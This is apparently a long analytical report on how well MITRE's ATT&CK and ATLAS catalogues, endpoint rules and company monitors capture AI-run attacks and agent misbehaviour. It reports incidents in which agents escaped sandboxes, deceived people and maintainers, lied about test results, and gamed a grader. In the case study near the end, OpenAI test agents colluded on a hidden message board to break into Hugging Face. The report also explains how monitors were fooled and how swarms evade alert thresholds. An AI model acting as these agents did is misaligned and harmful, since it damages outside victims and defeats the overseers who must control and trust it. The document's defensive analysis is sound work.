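Guru and colleagues' findings still provide some evidence that AI-assisted attackers, at least those Anthropic caught, mostly used familiar methods up to March 2026. The analysts were looking for what ATT&CK lacked, and they had access to the accounts' activity on Anthropic's services, which a victim never sees. The gaps they reported were all about autonomy: an AI running the whole attack chain, changing course in real time or acting without human approval. They did not report a new way of stealing a password or getting data out, and they would probably have mentioned a striking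 one if they had found it.

A stronger test would have two people label each action independently, because even specialists often disagree about which ATT&CK label to use. The labellers would be allowed to say that no label fits. The test would also record the order of the steps and compare the results with intrusions by people who had similar goals and got about as far.

### From a catalogue entry to an alarm

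A correct match helps a defender only if her software has a rule for the technique. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) examined the rules of three commercial products that detect attacks on company computers. They used a snapshot from October 2022, when ATT&CK listed 191 techniques for company networks.

| Product | Rules with ATT&CK labels | Techniques covered | Counting only rules rated high-risk |
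|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 55% | No risk rating |
| Splunk | 911 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 48% | 26% |

The last column matters because analysts are likely to look at high-risk alerts first. A technique that has only low-risk rules counts as covered in an advertisement, but its alerts may wait behind hundreds of others.

Together, the three products covered 138 of the 191 techniques. Virkud and colleagues read MITRE's descriptions of the other 53 to find out why the products had no rules for them. For 21, the suggested detection methods didn't work well, often because they would cause too many false alarms. MITRE warned of such difficulties for 14 of these. Covering every technique could therefore make a product worse by adding many alerts that nobody trusts. Some of the remaining techniques happened on systems that the products don't monitor, and four required software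 that follows a chain of events, which rule-based products often couldn't do.

Coverage was lowest for what attackers do before they reach the victim. The three products together covered 2 of the 7 techniques under Resource Development, the tactic that includes writing malware. The vendors aren't really at fault, since attackers write malware on their own computers. But writing malware was also the most common use of Claude in Anthropic's data. The company that runs the model can see much of the activity that Guru and colleagues matched to the catalogue, while the victim can't.

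The products also differed in how they labeled the same threats. Virkud and colleagues found 37 specific threats, such as a piece of malware or a hacking group, for which at least two products had dedicated rules, and compared the ATT&CK labels on those rules. Agreement was generally poor for the nine threats that had rules in all three products. Vendors often chose different labels that were equally defensible. One Splunk rule had six technique labels, linked to five tactics, because the activity it detects can help an intruder at several stages of an attack. An analyst's view of an attacker's purpose could therefore depend on which product she used.

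This weakens one of the main advantages claimed for human-like attacks, that an analyst can tell from a match what the behaviour is for. The same uncertainty presumably affects the labels on Anthropic's 832 accounts, and Guru and colleagues don't report how often two labellers would agree.

Virkud and colleagues stress that a product without a rule for a particular threat may still catch it with a more general rule. Their snapshot is also four years old, and the products have surely changed since.

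*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026), the newest work, describes a stricter measure of coverage than whether a technique has a rule. The method, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, divides each technique into implementations, which are the substantially different ways of carrying it out. If a technique has eight implementations and a company's rules detect two, its coverage of that technique is 2/8. The coloured charts that security teams commonly use would show the same technique in green. The researchers used a language model for much of the sorting and drew the implementations from ATT&CK's own examples and a public collection of attack tests, so the list can't include a method that nobody has recorded.

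The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has since applied this approach to 144 public detection rules for Windows and to the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group known for using tools already on its victims' systems. The Center's *Blog Posts* report that rules covering many of Volt Typhoon's techniques can still miss some ways of carrying them out or detect them unreliably. The intruders were human and used catalogued techniques, so these gaps exist even when the attackers are people.

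Public comparisons between products are changing too. Vendors have long advertised their results in MITRE's evaluations. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos joined a testing programme run by the British firm SE Labs in September, as MITRE's evaluations faced changes.

Even patchy coverage may be enough to notice a long attack. Suppose an intruder uses 30 techniques, as GTG-1002 did, against a product that has rules for 52% of techniques and detects two of eight implementations of each. Each step then has a 13% chance of setting off an alert. If the steps are independent and the product can see all of them, the chance of at least one alert is 98%. If the analyst reads only high-risk alerts, which cover 25% of techniques, the chance is still 86%.

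But out of 30 steps, she would get about four alerts in the first case and two in the second. They would arrive among false alarms, possibly from different machines and with inconsistent labels. Understanding the operation is harder than noticing something, because she has to realise that the alerts belong together and fill in the 26 or more steps that her software missed. The human playbook is a real help with both. The independence assumption is also favourable to her, since an intruder who knows how to avoid one rule can probably avoid others.

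### What ATLAS adds

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has much the same layout as ATT&CK. The July 2026 version has 16 tactics, 14 of which match ATT&CK tactics but target AI systems. Lateral Movement, for example, means moving through a victim's AI environment, such as from one machine to the store where a company keeps its models. The other two, which have no counterpart in ATT&CK, cover gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a substitute model to practise on.

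ATLAS also labels techniques by maturity, as feasible, demonstrated or used in real attacks. If an agent's behaviour matches a technique that researchers have only shown to be feasible, the match is poor evidence that human attackers behave that way.

Recent additions deal with agents. Zenity, a security company that worked with MITRE on these additions, counts 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques in one update. MITRE's *AI Agent* describes attackers who take control of an agent already running on the victim's system and use it to relay their commands. A related entry, *Local AI Agent*, points out that whoever controls such an agent gets all its access, which may include files, passwords and the ability to run programs.

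Like the intruder with an administrator's password, a hijacked agent is hard to monitor because reading files and running commands is its normal work. But the company may at least be able to read the agent's reasoning.

One ATLAS entry, *Deploy AI Agent* (as reproduced in PromptRiskDB), comes closer to describing an attacker with his own agent. In it, the attacker launches an agent inside the victim's environment to act on his behalf. GTG-1002 doesn't fit this well, because the attackers ran Claude Code on their own machine and directed it at ordinary servers. Such an operation uses AI but doesn't attack an AI system, so it falls largely outside ATLAS's intended scope, and ATT&CK has to cover it.

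### An entry for autonomous attacks

Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories to ATT&CK that cut across the existing ones. These would record that an AI chose the targets, linked the steps or changed the plan without a person's approval. Anthropic has been discussing this with MITRE and is developing its own signals for detecting such behaviour in the meantime.

Shared names would make it easier to compare incidents and count the attacks an AI ran. It is less clear that they would help a victim detect one. Anthropic can see a person hand over the whole operation to Claude, but the victim sees only commands and logins, which look much the same whether a person or a model chose them. The victim would have to infer autonomy from indirect signs, such as speed or many simultaneous lines of attack. Differences of this kind appeared in the university penetration test, but a person using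 ordinary scripts can also work quickly on many machines.

According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, defenders also know almost nothing about the signatures and behaviour of attacking agents. They expect this knowledge to be hard to build up. A conventional worm does the same thing on every machine it infects, so one signature can stop all the copies, whereas an agent can adapt at each step. An early example is malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team documented in 2025, which got its commands from a language model during the attack instead of carrying them in its code.

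This is a forecast, and some of the evidence is against it. When one model imitated five hacking groups in the practice networks, it started its attacks the same way each time, and the techniques in Anthropic's data changed little over a year. An agent that can vary its behaviour may not do so unless its instructions or training give it a reason. Still, command text can vary a great deal while the technique stays the same, so the forecast could hold for commands even if techniques change little.

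To collect the missing evidence, Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that researchers and companies run decoy systems to attract attacking agents, and that AI companies report incidents in a standard format. They also propose an international exchange where AI companies and cloud providers would pool what they see. Pooling matters because attackers can divide an operation between models. In a case that researchers uncovered in February 2026, whoever broke into Mexican government systems and water utilities used both Claude and OpenAI's models, so neither company's records alone would necessarily show the whole operation.

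Another proposal is to give legitimate agents verifiable identities when they deal with power companies, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Criminals' agents wouldn't identify themselves, but if legitimate agents did, a defender could stop treating their odd habits as normal in unidentified traffic, and an unidentified agent would stand out more.

MITRE has acted on part of this. MITRE says its October release added an entry for the Mexican breach, so defenders can now study that operation as a recorded campaign. The release also added AI techniques, three of which Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* marks as new: Direct Prompt Injection, Indirect Prompt Injection and Anti-Automation Evasion. The first two are attacks on AI systems, in which an attacker plants or sends text that makes the system follow the attacker's instructions. The third concerns getting past defences against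 automated activity. None of the three covers what set GTG-1002 apart, which was that the AI itself decided what to do next.

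## Monitoring of everyday agents: false alarms and misbehaviour outside the attack catalogue

Many monitored agents are coding assistants for a company's own staff. These assistants write software, install what it needs and work out why it fails. A monitor built on ATT&CK may flag their harmless work because intruders do the same things, or miss misbehaviour that intruders have no reason to engage in.

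### Harmless agents that set off intruder rules

Some of the clearest data on false alarms come from Sophos, a security vendor whose software monitors company computers for signs of intrusion. *When AI agents look like attackers* analyses the rules that agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex triggered on its customers' Windows machines over seven days in June 2026. Some of these rules block an action, while others silently record it. The table breaks down the hits by tactic, counting the number of machines affected.

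| Tactic | Rules that block | Rules that only record |
|---|---|---|
| Credential Access (stealing passwords) | 56.2% | under 10% |
| Execution (running hostile code) | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion (hiding from defences) | under 5% | 38.5% |
| Command and Control (communicating with hijacked machines) | under 5% | 34.0% |

The rule that triggered the most password alerts detects programs that decrypt login details stored by a browser. In one case, Claude Code was using a popular add-on that lets an agent operate a web browser, and the add-on decrypted this data as part of its normal work. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign but thinks the alert was justified, because a password thief would decrypt the same data.

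In another case, Codex tried to download the installer for the programming language Python from its official website. It used a Windows utility that intruders often misuse, and Sophos's software blocked it. Over the next ten minutes Codex tried several variations, then switched to a second utility that intruders also misuse, and the software blocked that too. Sophos points out that changing tools after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, and that harmless agents now do it routinely.

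A clue to intrusion becomes weaker when agents doing ordinary work often produce it too. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all intruders switch tools after a block, and 1% of ordinary sessions include such a switch. Seeing a switch then multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 50. If agents come to run a fifth of the ordinary sessions and switch tools in 30% of them, the ordinary rate rises to 6.8% and the clue multiplies the odds by only about seven. The clue weakens, even though intruders behave as before, because B, the distribution of ordinary work, has moved towards their behaviour.

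It has probably moved because agents learned from people. The two download utilities appear in administrators' guides as well as in incident reports, and Codex chose them without prompting. Another Sophos rule, more than five years old, detects a way of formatting commands that attackers once used to lightly disguise them. Agents now format some of their commands similarly, and Sophos has adjusted the rule to reduce false alarms.

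The analysts told agents from attackers mainly by context, such as which program had started each command, where a download came from and what the agent had been doing just before. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense recommends roughly the same kinds of context for ambiguous techniques. This context wasn't always enough. For example, Cursor tried to place a script in the folder of programs that Windows runs at startup, which is a common way for intruders to keep their access. The file's name suggested an ordinary application, but without the script's contents Sophos couldn't confirm what it was for.

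If a company exempted known agents from its rules, as the remote-login rule exempts known administrators, it would get fewer false alarms, but an attacker who hijacked a coding agent would also be exempt. Sophos wants to adjust some rules and leave others alone, because it is risky for an agent to list every stored password on a machine, no matter who asked it to. In the case where Claude Code did this, the user had turned off the permission requests that would normally let a person stop it.

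Sophos calls the analysis a first pass and says the shift in normal activity "is not large yet". The analysis gives shares but not totals, so it doesn't show how often a coding agent sets off an alarm, or whether a human programmer doing the same job would set off fewer.

### Misbehaviour without a catalogue entry

Google DeepMind found that most of the events its monitors flagged in about a million coding tasks came from agents that misread an instruction or pursued a user's goal too eagerly (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*). An overeager agent can still do damage, for instance by deleting data. ATT&CK's entry for destroying data was written with saboteurs in mind, and an analyst who read the deletion as sabotage would be wrong about why the agent did it.

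In May, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published a wider record of misbehaviour in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored agents. METR investigated whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it hard to shut down.

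METR's *Progress Report* (2026) collected incidents from companies' published documents, from private reports by the companies, and from cheating on METR's own tasks. The evaluators rated each incident on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user had allowed, and deceptiveness measures what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal evidence.

Some of this behaviour would fit in ATT&CK. Agents broke out of sandboxes, got round safeguards, used exploits to reach the internet and erased evidence, as human intruders do. But agents also lied to users about their work, discouraged people from looking into false statements, and cheated on tests. ATT&CK has no entries for a programmer who falsely says the tests passed, because intruders don't report on their work to anyone at the company they break into.

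When faced with hard tasks, agents routinely deceived or overreached, usually to finish the job or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The agents in these incidents therefore most resemble employees who cut corners and cover it up. Any manager would understand such behaviour once she saw it, but it is hard to notice, because a false progress report is just text and doesn't trigger a rule about logins or network traffic.

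Google DeepMind has started its own catalogue, which Kahn describes as closely modelled on ATT&CK. It has three categories: loss of control, such as a model setting up a hidden copy of itself inside the company; direct harm, such as stealing a model's weights; and work sabotage, such as quietly degrading safety research. ATT&CK already covers much of what an agent would do to steal weights, but far less of what it could do to sabotage work, such as presenting flawed results and hiding the flaws. Google DeepMind's paper counts such sabotage among the hardest harms to detect.

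ATT&CK rests only on recorded attacks, but at least the worst entries in the new catalogue must be predictions, because Google DeepMind says that truly dangerous autonomous agents don't exist yet, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026). Rules based on predictions may help, but they depend on people correctly imagining what an agent would do, which is hardest for strategies unlike human ones.

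The company's security chief, John Flynn, proposes defining normal behaviour instead. Kahn reports that Flynn thinks permissions based on job roles break down for agents, because one agent may do several people's jobs. Flynn wants a monitor that compares an agent's behaviour with how it should behave in each task and can cut off its access when the two differ. In effect, each task would have its own B. This should catch an agent that opens a customer database while fixing a web page, even if it has permission to use the database for other work. But the monitor would need a good record of normal behaviour for every task, and many tasks are new.

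### Nineteen actions in a cyber test

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AISI gives an unusually detailed account of agents exceeding their instructions. In a July 2026 evaluation, seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI counted 19 actions against real people and organisations on the live internet, which occurred in 10 of the 122 runs.

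| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 21% rate for Mythos 5 is a poor estimate of how often a fresh agent would do this. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs weren't independent.

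In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The next table compares the main behaviours with MITRE's two catalogues.

| What agents did | Closest entry |
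|---|---|
| Tried to plant malicious code in a public software project | ATT&CK, as a supply-chain compromise |
| Researched the maintainers and created false identities | ATT&CK, as preparation for an attack |
| Sent people messages and files to get them to run harmful code | ATT&CK, as phishing |
| Edited earlier posts to look innocent | ATT&CK in part, as removing traces |
| Planted instructions for other AI systems to follow | ATLAS, and ATT&CK since October |
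| Left public offers of help, with reusable accounts, for other agents on the same challenge | None |

Nearly everything in the table has a name, in most cases one from human crime. AISI calls the behaviour novel, which is fair for AI agents, but fraudsters have long used false identities to win trust. The case is better evidence of human-like strategy than GTG-1002 because no person chose these steps, and AISI never told the agent to deceive anyone. The offers of help resemble human crime less. Human attackers usually share tools and accounts with people they know or who pay them, while these agents left theirs for strangers with the same task.

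Even so, ATT&CK would have been a poor guide for a monitor here. AISI had asked the agents to attack a simulated network, so sanctioned work would have constantly set off the same rules. The important difference was whether the target was inside the exercise, and a catalogue of techniques doesn't record who is allowed to do what to whom. The same is true of much of the overreach in METR's incidents.

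The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July but went unnoticed for three days, until AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Attackers are known for using Tor, so a human-like step led to the agent's detection. Understanding the activity took much less time than noticing it. The team found the malicious code proposal soon after starting to review the agent's activity, and shut down every run within an hour of the alert. Outside AISI, a maintainer had refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it had opened it only in an isolated environment. These events fit the idea that familiar attacks are easy to interpret, including for people who have no access to the agent's reasoning.

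AISI can't say when the agent understood that its targets were real, or how far it thought it was in a fictional test. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led it to think the challenge had no solution within the rules, but it behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI found no resulting harm, but says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

### How well company monitors work

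In early 2026, monitors that read an agent's reasoning had a good chance of working. METR found that the most advanced models at all four companies relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and that their design made long step-by-step reasoning impossible without it. The companies also said they hadn't deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible, which makes it more likely that the readable text reflected how the models worked. METR's finding is already dated, given what GPT-6 Astra can do without visible reasoning.

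METR found that the monitors in use caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The researcher had the large advantage of being able to plan in private. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, so METR judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same. The agents were also weak at stealth and at anticipating an opponent. Both protections depend on models still lacking these abilities.

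Companies often use one AI model to monitor another. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios that this oversight would break down if the monitoring model did not report failures in order to protect the other model.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, gave METR's opinion of Anthropic's August risk assessment. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" in its previous report to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic and colleagues thought "low" was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

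They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that the public version left out made them think the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A year earlier, METR had warned in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic might be overconfident about how reliable its monitoring was.

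The October review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions didn't change. The May report has comparable limits. Companies could leave the project without anyone announcing it, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment.

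### How much the monitors missed

Like Anthropic's study of banned accounts, these records start with something that somebody noticed, so they can't show what share of misbehaviour goes unseen.

A review can miss misbehaviour by leaving out the relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests. The instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. It missed the fourth because it left out a set of transcripts with internet access, so being better at recognising misbehaviour would not have helped. Anthropic discovered this case only in August, while gathering material for METR.

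Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test, because a search that misses a third of such incidents would still find all four about 20% of the time if each case is independent. The first scan looked for internet access, so it wasn't designed to find an agent that misled a colleague about its results.

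Everyday monitoring has had the same kind of gaps. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading agents, so some of those uses previously lacked it.

One way to estimate how many cases monitors miss is to run two independent monitors and compare their lists. Suppose, for illustration, that one catches 40 cases of misbehaviour, the other catches 30, and 12 cases appear on both lists. The second monitor then caught 30% of what the first one found. If it also caught 30% of all cases, there were about 100, and both monitors missed about 42. But if both monitors rely on ATT&CK, they will tend to catch the same familiar cases. With 24 cases on both lists, the same calculation gives a total of 50 with only four missed, no matter how many unfamiliar cases both monitors actually missed.

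Testers can also plant misbehaviour and count how much of it the monitors catch, much as METR's researcher did inside Anthropic. This gives a real detection rate, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought to plant.

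## A case in detail: the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Testers can plant only the kinds of misbehaviour they think of, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have anticipated what its agents did in July 2026. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In this test, an agent must attack a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

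OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a second account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information, though the three say they marked every redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

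### Two months of alarms

The trouble started when agents couldn't finish their tasks. On 8 May, during training, an agent needed files from the internet but couldn't get online. It tried to get out through the server that supplies agents with software packages, failed, and happened to leave a file there. On 12 May another agent that was missing a file guessed that agents elsewhere might have it, and left a note on the same server asking for a copy. The next day other agents found such notes and began writing their own, and the server became a message board. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they could use the server this way without breaking into anything.

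By 26 May agents had reached the internet through this server. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed an agent using both the board and the forbidden internet access. On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the server. The next day a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network, a common early step in human intrusions. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

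Late on 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server. Responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorised, took the server offline and replaced it, which erased the messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders of its incident response still didn't know that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July.

On 8 July agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board on the rebuilt server. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face logins that users had accidentally made public, and posted them for the others. Early on Saturday 11 July, agents got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data, and by that afternoon they were running their own commands there. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one program on one machine to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines.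 They also copied private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on Monday 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual requests connected with the package server, and responders traced them to ExploitGym. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of these logins, and its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

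### Why the early alarms didn't help

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. The responders knew what the scanning was and which test had caused it, but they misjudged its importance. Scanning is common on a network that hosts hacking tests, so an intruder's typical behaviour is also part of ordinary work there. AISI had the same difficulty in its own July test. Anwar and colleagues call such a misjudgement an elicitation error.

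The message board was more unusual, but that didn't help either. At least two groups of OpenAI staff saw it before July, and nobody stopped it. OpenAI writes that agents' behaviour can take new forms that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Most companies have a team responsible for dealing with a stolen password, but apparently no team was responsible for dealing with agents leaving each other notes.

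By 19 July both the responders and the agents were quicker to act. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

OpenAI now expects the teams to pause the activity if the most serious kind of alert comes in and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This would help with an alert that nobody can explain, but it might not have helped on 27 June, when the responders had an explanation that was largely correct.

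### How Hugging Face recognised a machine

Hugging Face identified the intruder as an AI before anyone told it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, says that the company had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and that an autonomous agent system had carried it out from start to finish. The company therefore reached this conclusion within five days of the break-in, though it doesn't say exactly when.

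It lists several signs. The intruder carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. Its control channel ran on public web services and kept relocating. Its software looked like a framework for AI security research. These signs concern the operation's scale, tempo and tools rather than its techniques for breaking in, and they were the part that least resembled a human intrusion.

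Hugging Face discovered the compromise by correlating weak signals. Its software looks for anomalies and uses a language model to sort them. According to SANS, a security training organisation, each early probe was too minor to pass the threshold for escalation.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a defender can gain by correlating activity across sandboxes. Suppose the odds that a given visitor is an intruder start at 1 to 10,000, and each unusual probe multiplies them by 1.5. Thirty probes from one visitor raise the probability to 95%. If the same thirty probes come from ten sandboxes that look unrelated, three from each, the probability for each sandbox is about 0.03%. A swarm can therefore stay below every threshold even if no agent tries to be quiet, unless the defender works out that its members belong together.

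Hugging Face then had AI agents read more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It used GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines because the safeguards on commercial models had blocked the work, unable to distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* gives a total of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds, day and night.

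Investigators recovered these actions from the agents' own logs on an outside sandbox, which SANS says were full of the agents' monologues. A victim may get to read some of what a stranger's agent wrote, if the agent leaves it where investigators can find it. But they found these logs only after the intrusion, and SANS treats the text mainly as a nuisance because it was mixed with test code that looked like real malware.

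On 20 July the intruder's identity was still not public. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that day that AI agents were known to have run few earlier cyberattacks, if any. Hugging Face had guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open one. Both guesses suggest that a person was directing the attack for some purpose. Unlike GTG-1002, this operation had no human director, and analysts were unlikely to guess its purpose.

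### An attack on a company to pass a test

The agents were trying to get a passing grade. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated grader worked. Wijk's team had AI agents label the motives of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour, and each attacker could be given more than one motive.

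| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

According to the same labels, about 60% of the agents were mainly interested in the grader and about 30% in solutions or earlier attempts. Wijk and colleagues didn't check the labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. So even investigators who could read the agents' reasoning had some doubt about their purpose. Hugging Face, which had to judge from stolen logins and copied data, would reasonably have suspected espionage or extortion.

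The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the grader would check how they had obtained the flags, so they didn't submit them. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have got perfect scores. An observer who knew how the grader worked would have had little reason to predict the agents' behavior unless she also knew what they believed about the grading.

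The tasks themselves were a better predictor. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. A developer could use this without any theory of attackers, by most closely watching agents assigned tasks that no model has solved.

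### Which parts a person might have done

Most of the steps against Hugging Face are in every human playbook.

| Behaviour | How it compares with human intruders |
|---|---|
| Using logins that people had left exposed | Standard |
| Gaining privileges, moving between machines, copying data | Standard |
| Describing a malicious code change as a routine test | Standard deception |
| Trying thousands of routes, most of which failed | Standard in kind, unusual in scale |
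| Refusing to email a stranger to ask for access to data | Unlike most intruders, who readily deceive people |
| Recruiting hundreds of strangers in a few hours | Very rare |
| Ending one's own run to gather information for the others | No obvious precedent |

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the sequence "a classic attack pattern". Elastic, one of the vendors whose rules Virkud and colleagues examined, says that the path was familiar and that it already has rules to detect such behaviour. Elastic has an interest in saying so, but the claim is believable, since Hugging Face described the intrusion in terms that other security teams understood at once.

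The way the agents organised these steps was much less familiar. Over five days, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. In the first three hours, 53 agents wrote 1,188 messages. Agents took on specialised jobs, and a few became coordinators that handed out assignments. After one agent showed that Hugging Face's server would disclose files, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Criminals also have forums and divide up their work, but they don't usually share everything they find with hundreds of strangers for free within minutes.

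Some agents went further and gave up their own chance of passing. The group wanted to know what the grader did after an agent handed in its work, which agents normally couldn't see because their runs had ended. One coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little time left and persuade them to run experiments that would probably make them fail. An agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then decided: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed the grader would fail it anyway because it had already seen its flag.

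That reasoning makes the sacrifice fairly easy to understand. A defender without access to it would have seen only a run stopping early, which often happens when something breaks. On the evening of 9 July, seven of the agents in the study stopped within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. Another agent then warned the rest to stop an experiment because the volunteers running it had all gone silent. Wijk and colleagues didn't confirm that the experiment was the cause, and an engineer who saw the seven agents stop would most likely have suspected a server fault.

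The agents described all this in very human terms. They asked volunteers to accept "permadeath", a video-game term for a character's permanent death, and wrote of altruism and of duty to "the collective". They also developed conventions familiar from offices, such as personal mailboxes, vetoes and, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, signed messages. At least two agents came up with mailboxes separately. That could be convergence, because agents sharing a crowded board need some way to sort messages, or it could be imitation by copies of a model that had read about mailboxes. Marks and colleagues' account of human-like characters fits the vocabulary well, but it explains less about how a thousand copies of one character behave when they interact on a server.

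Some of the messages were nearly unreadable to outsiders. The first request for help on the main board was a string of abbreviations that seemed to need far more context, but other agents often understood such messages immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents could do this because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. No human group has quite this advantage, which let the agents write in a shorthand that a monitor would have to decode.

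### What the reasoning revealed

The agents were much more open in their private reasoning than in their messages. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many agents wrote plainly that they were breaking the rules. One noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the practice target. Another admitted that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In these transcripts, agents often saw the difference between the test they were given and an intrusion into Hugging Face, and went ahead anyway. This contradicts Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent*, which says that the model didn't see the difference.

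A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human about the misbehaviour, and none that tried. Some thought it wasn't their job, or saw no way to do it. Others reported their concerns to the message board, which they treated as the proper authority. Scruples did occasionally change how agents acted. One agent, working from a system that agents had broken into, asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent working from the same system vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed. A monitor looking for the strategies human attackers use would have expected the email, since tricking people is one of the most common ways to break into a company.

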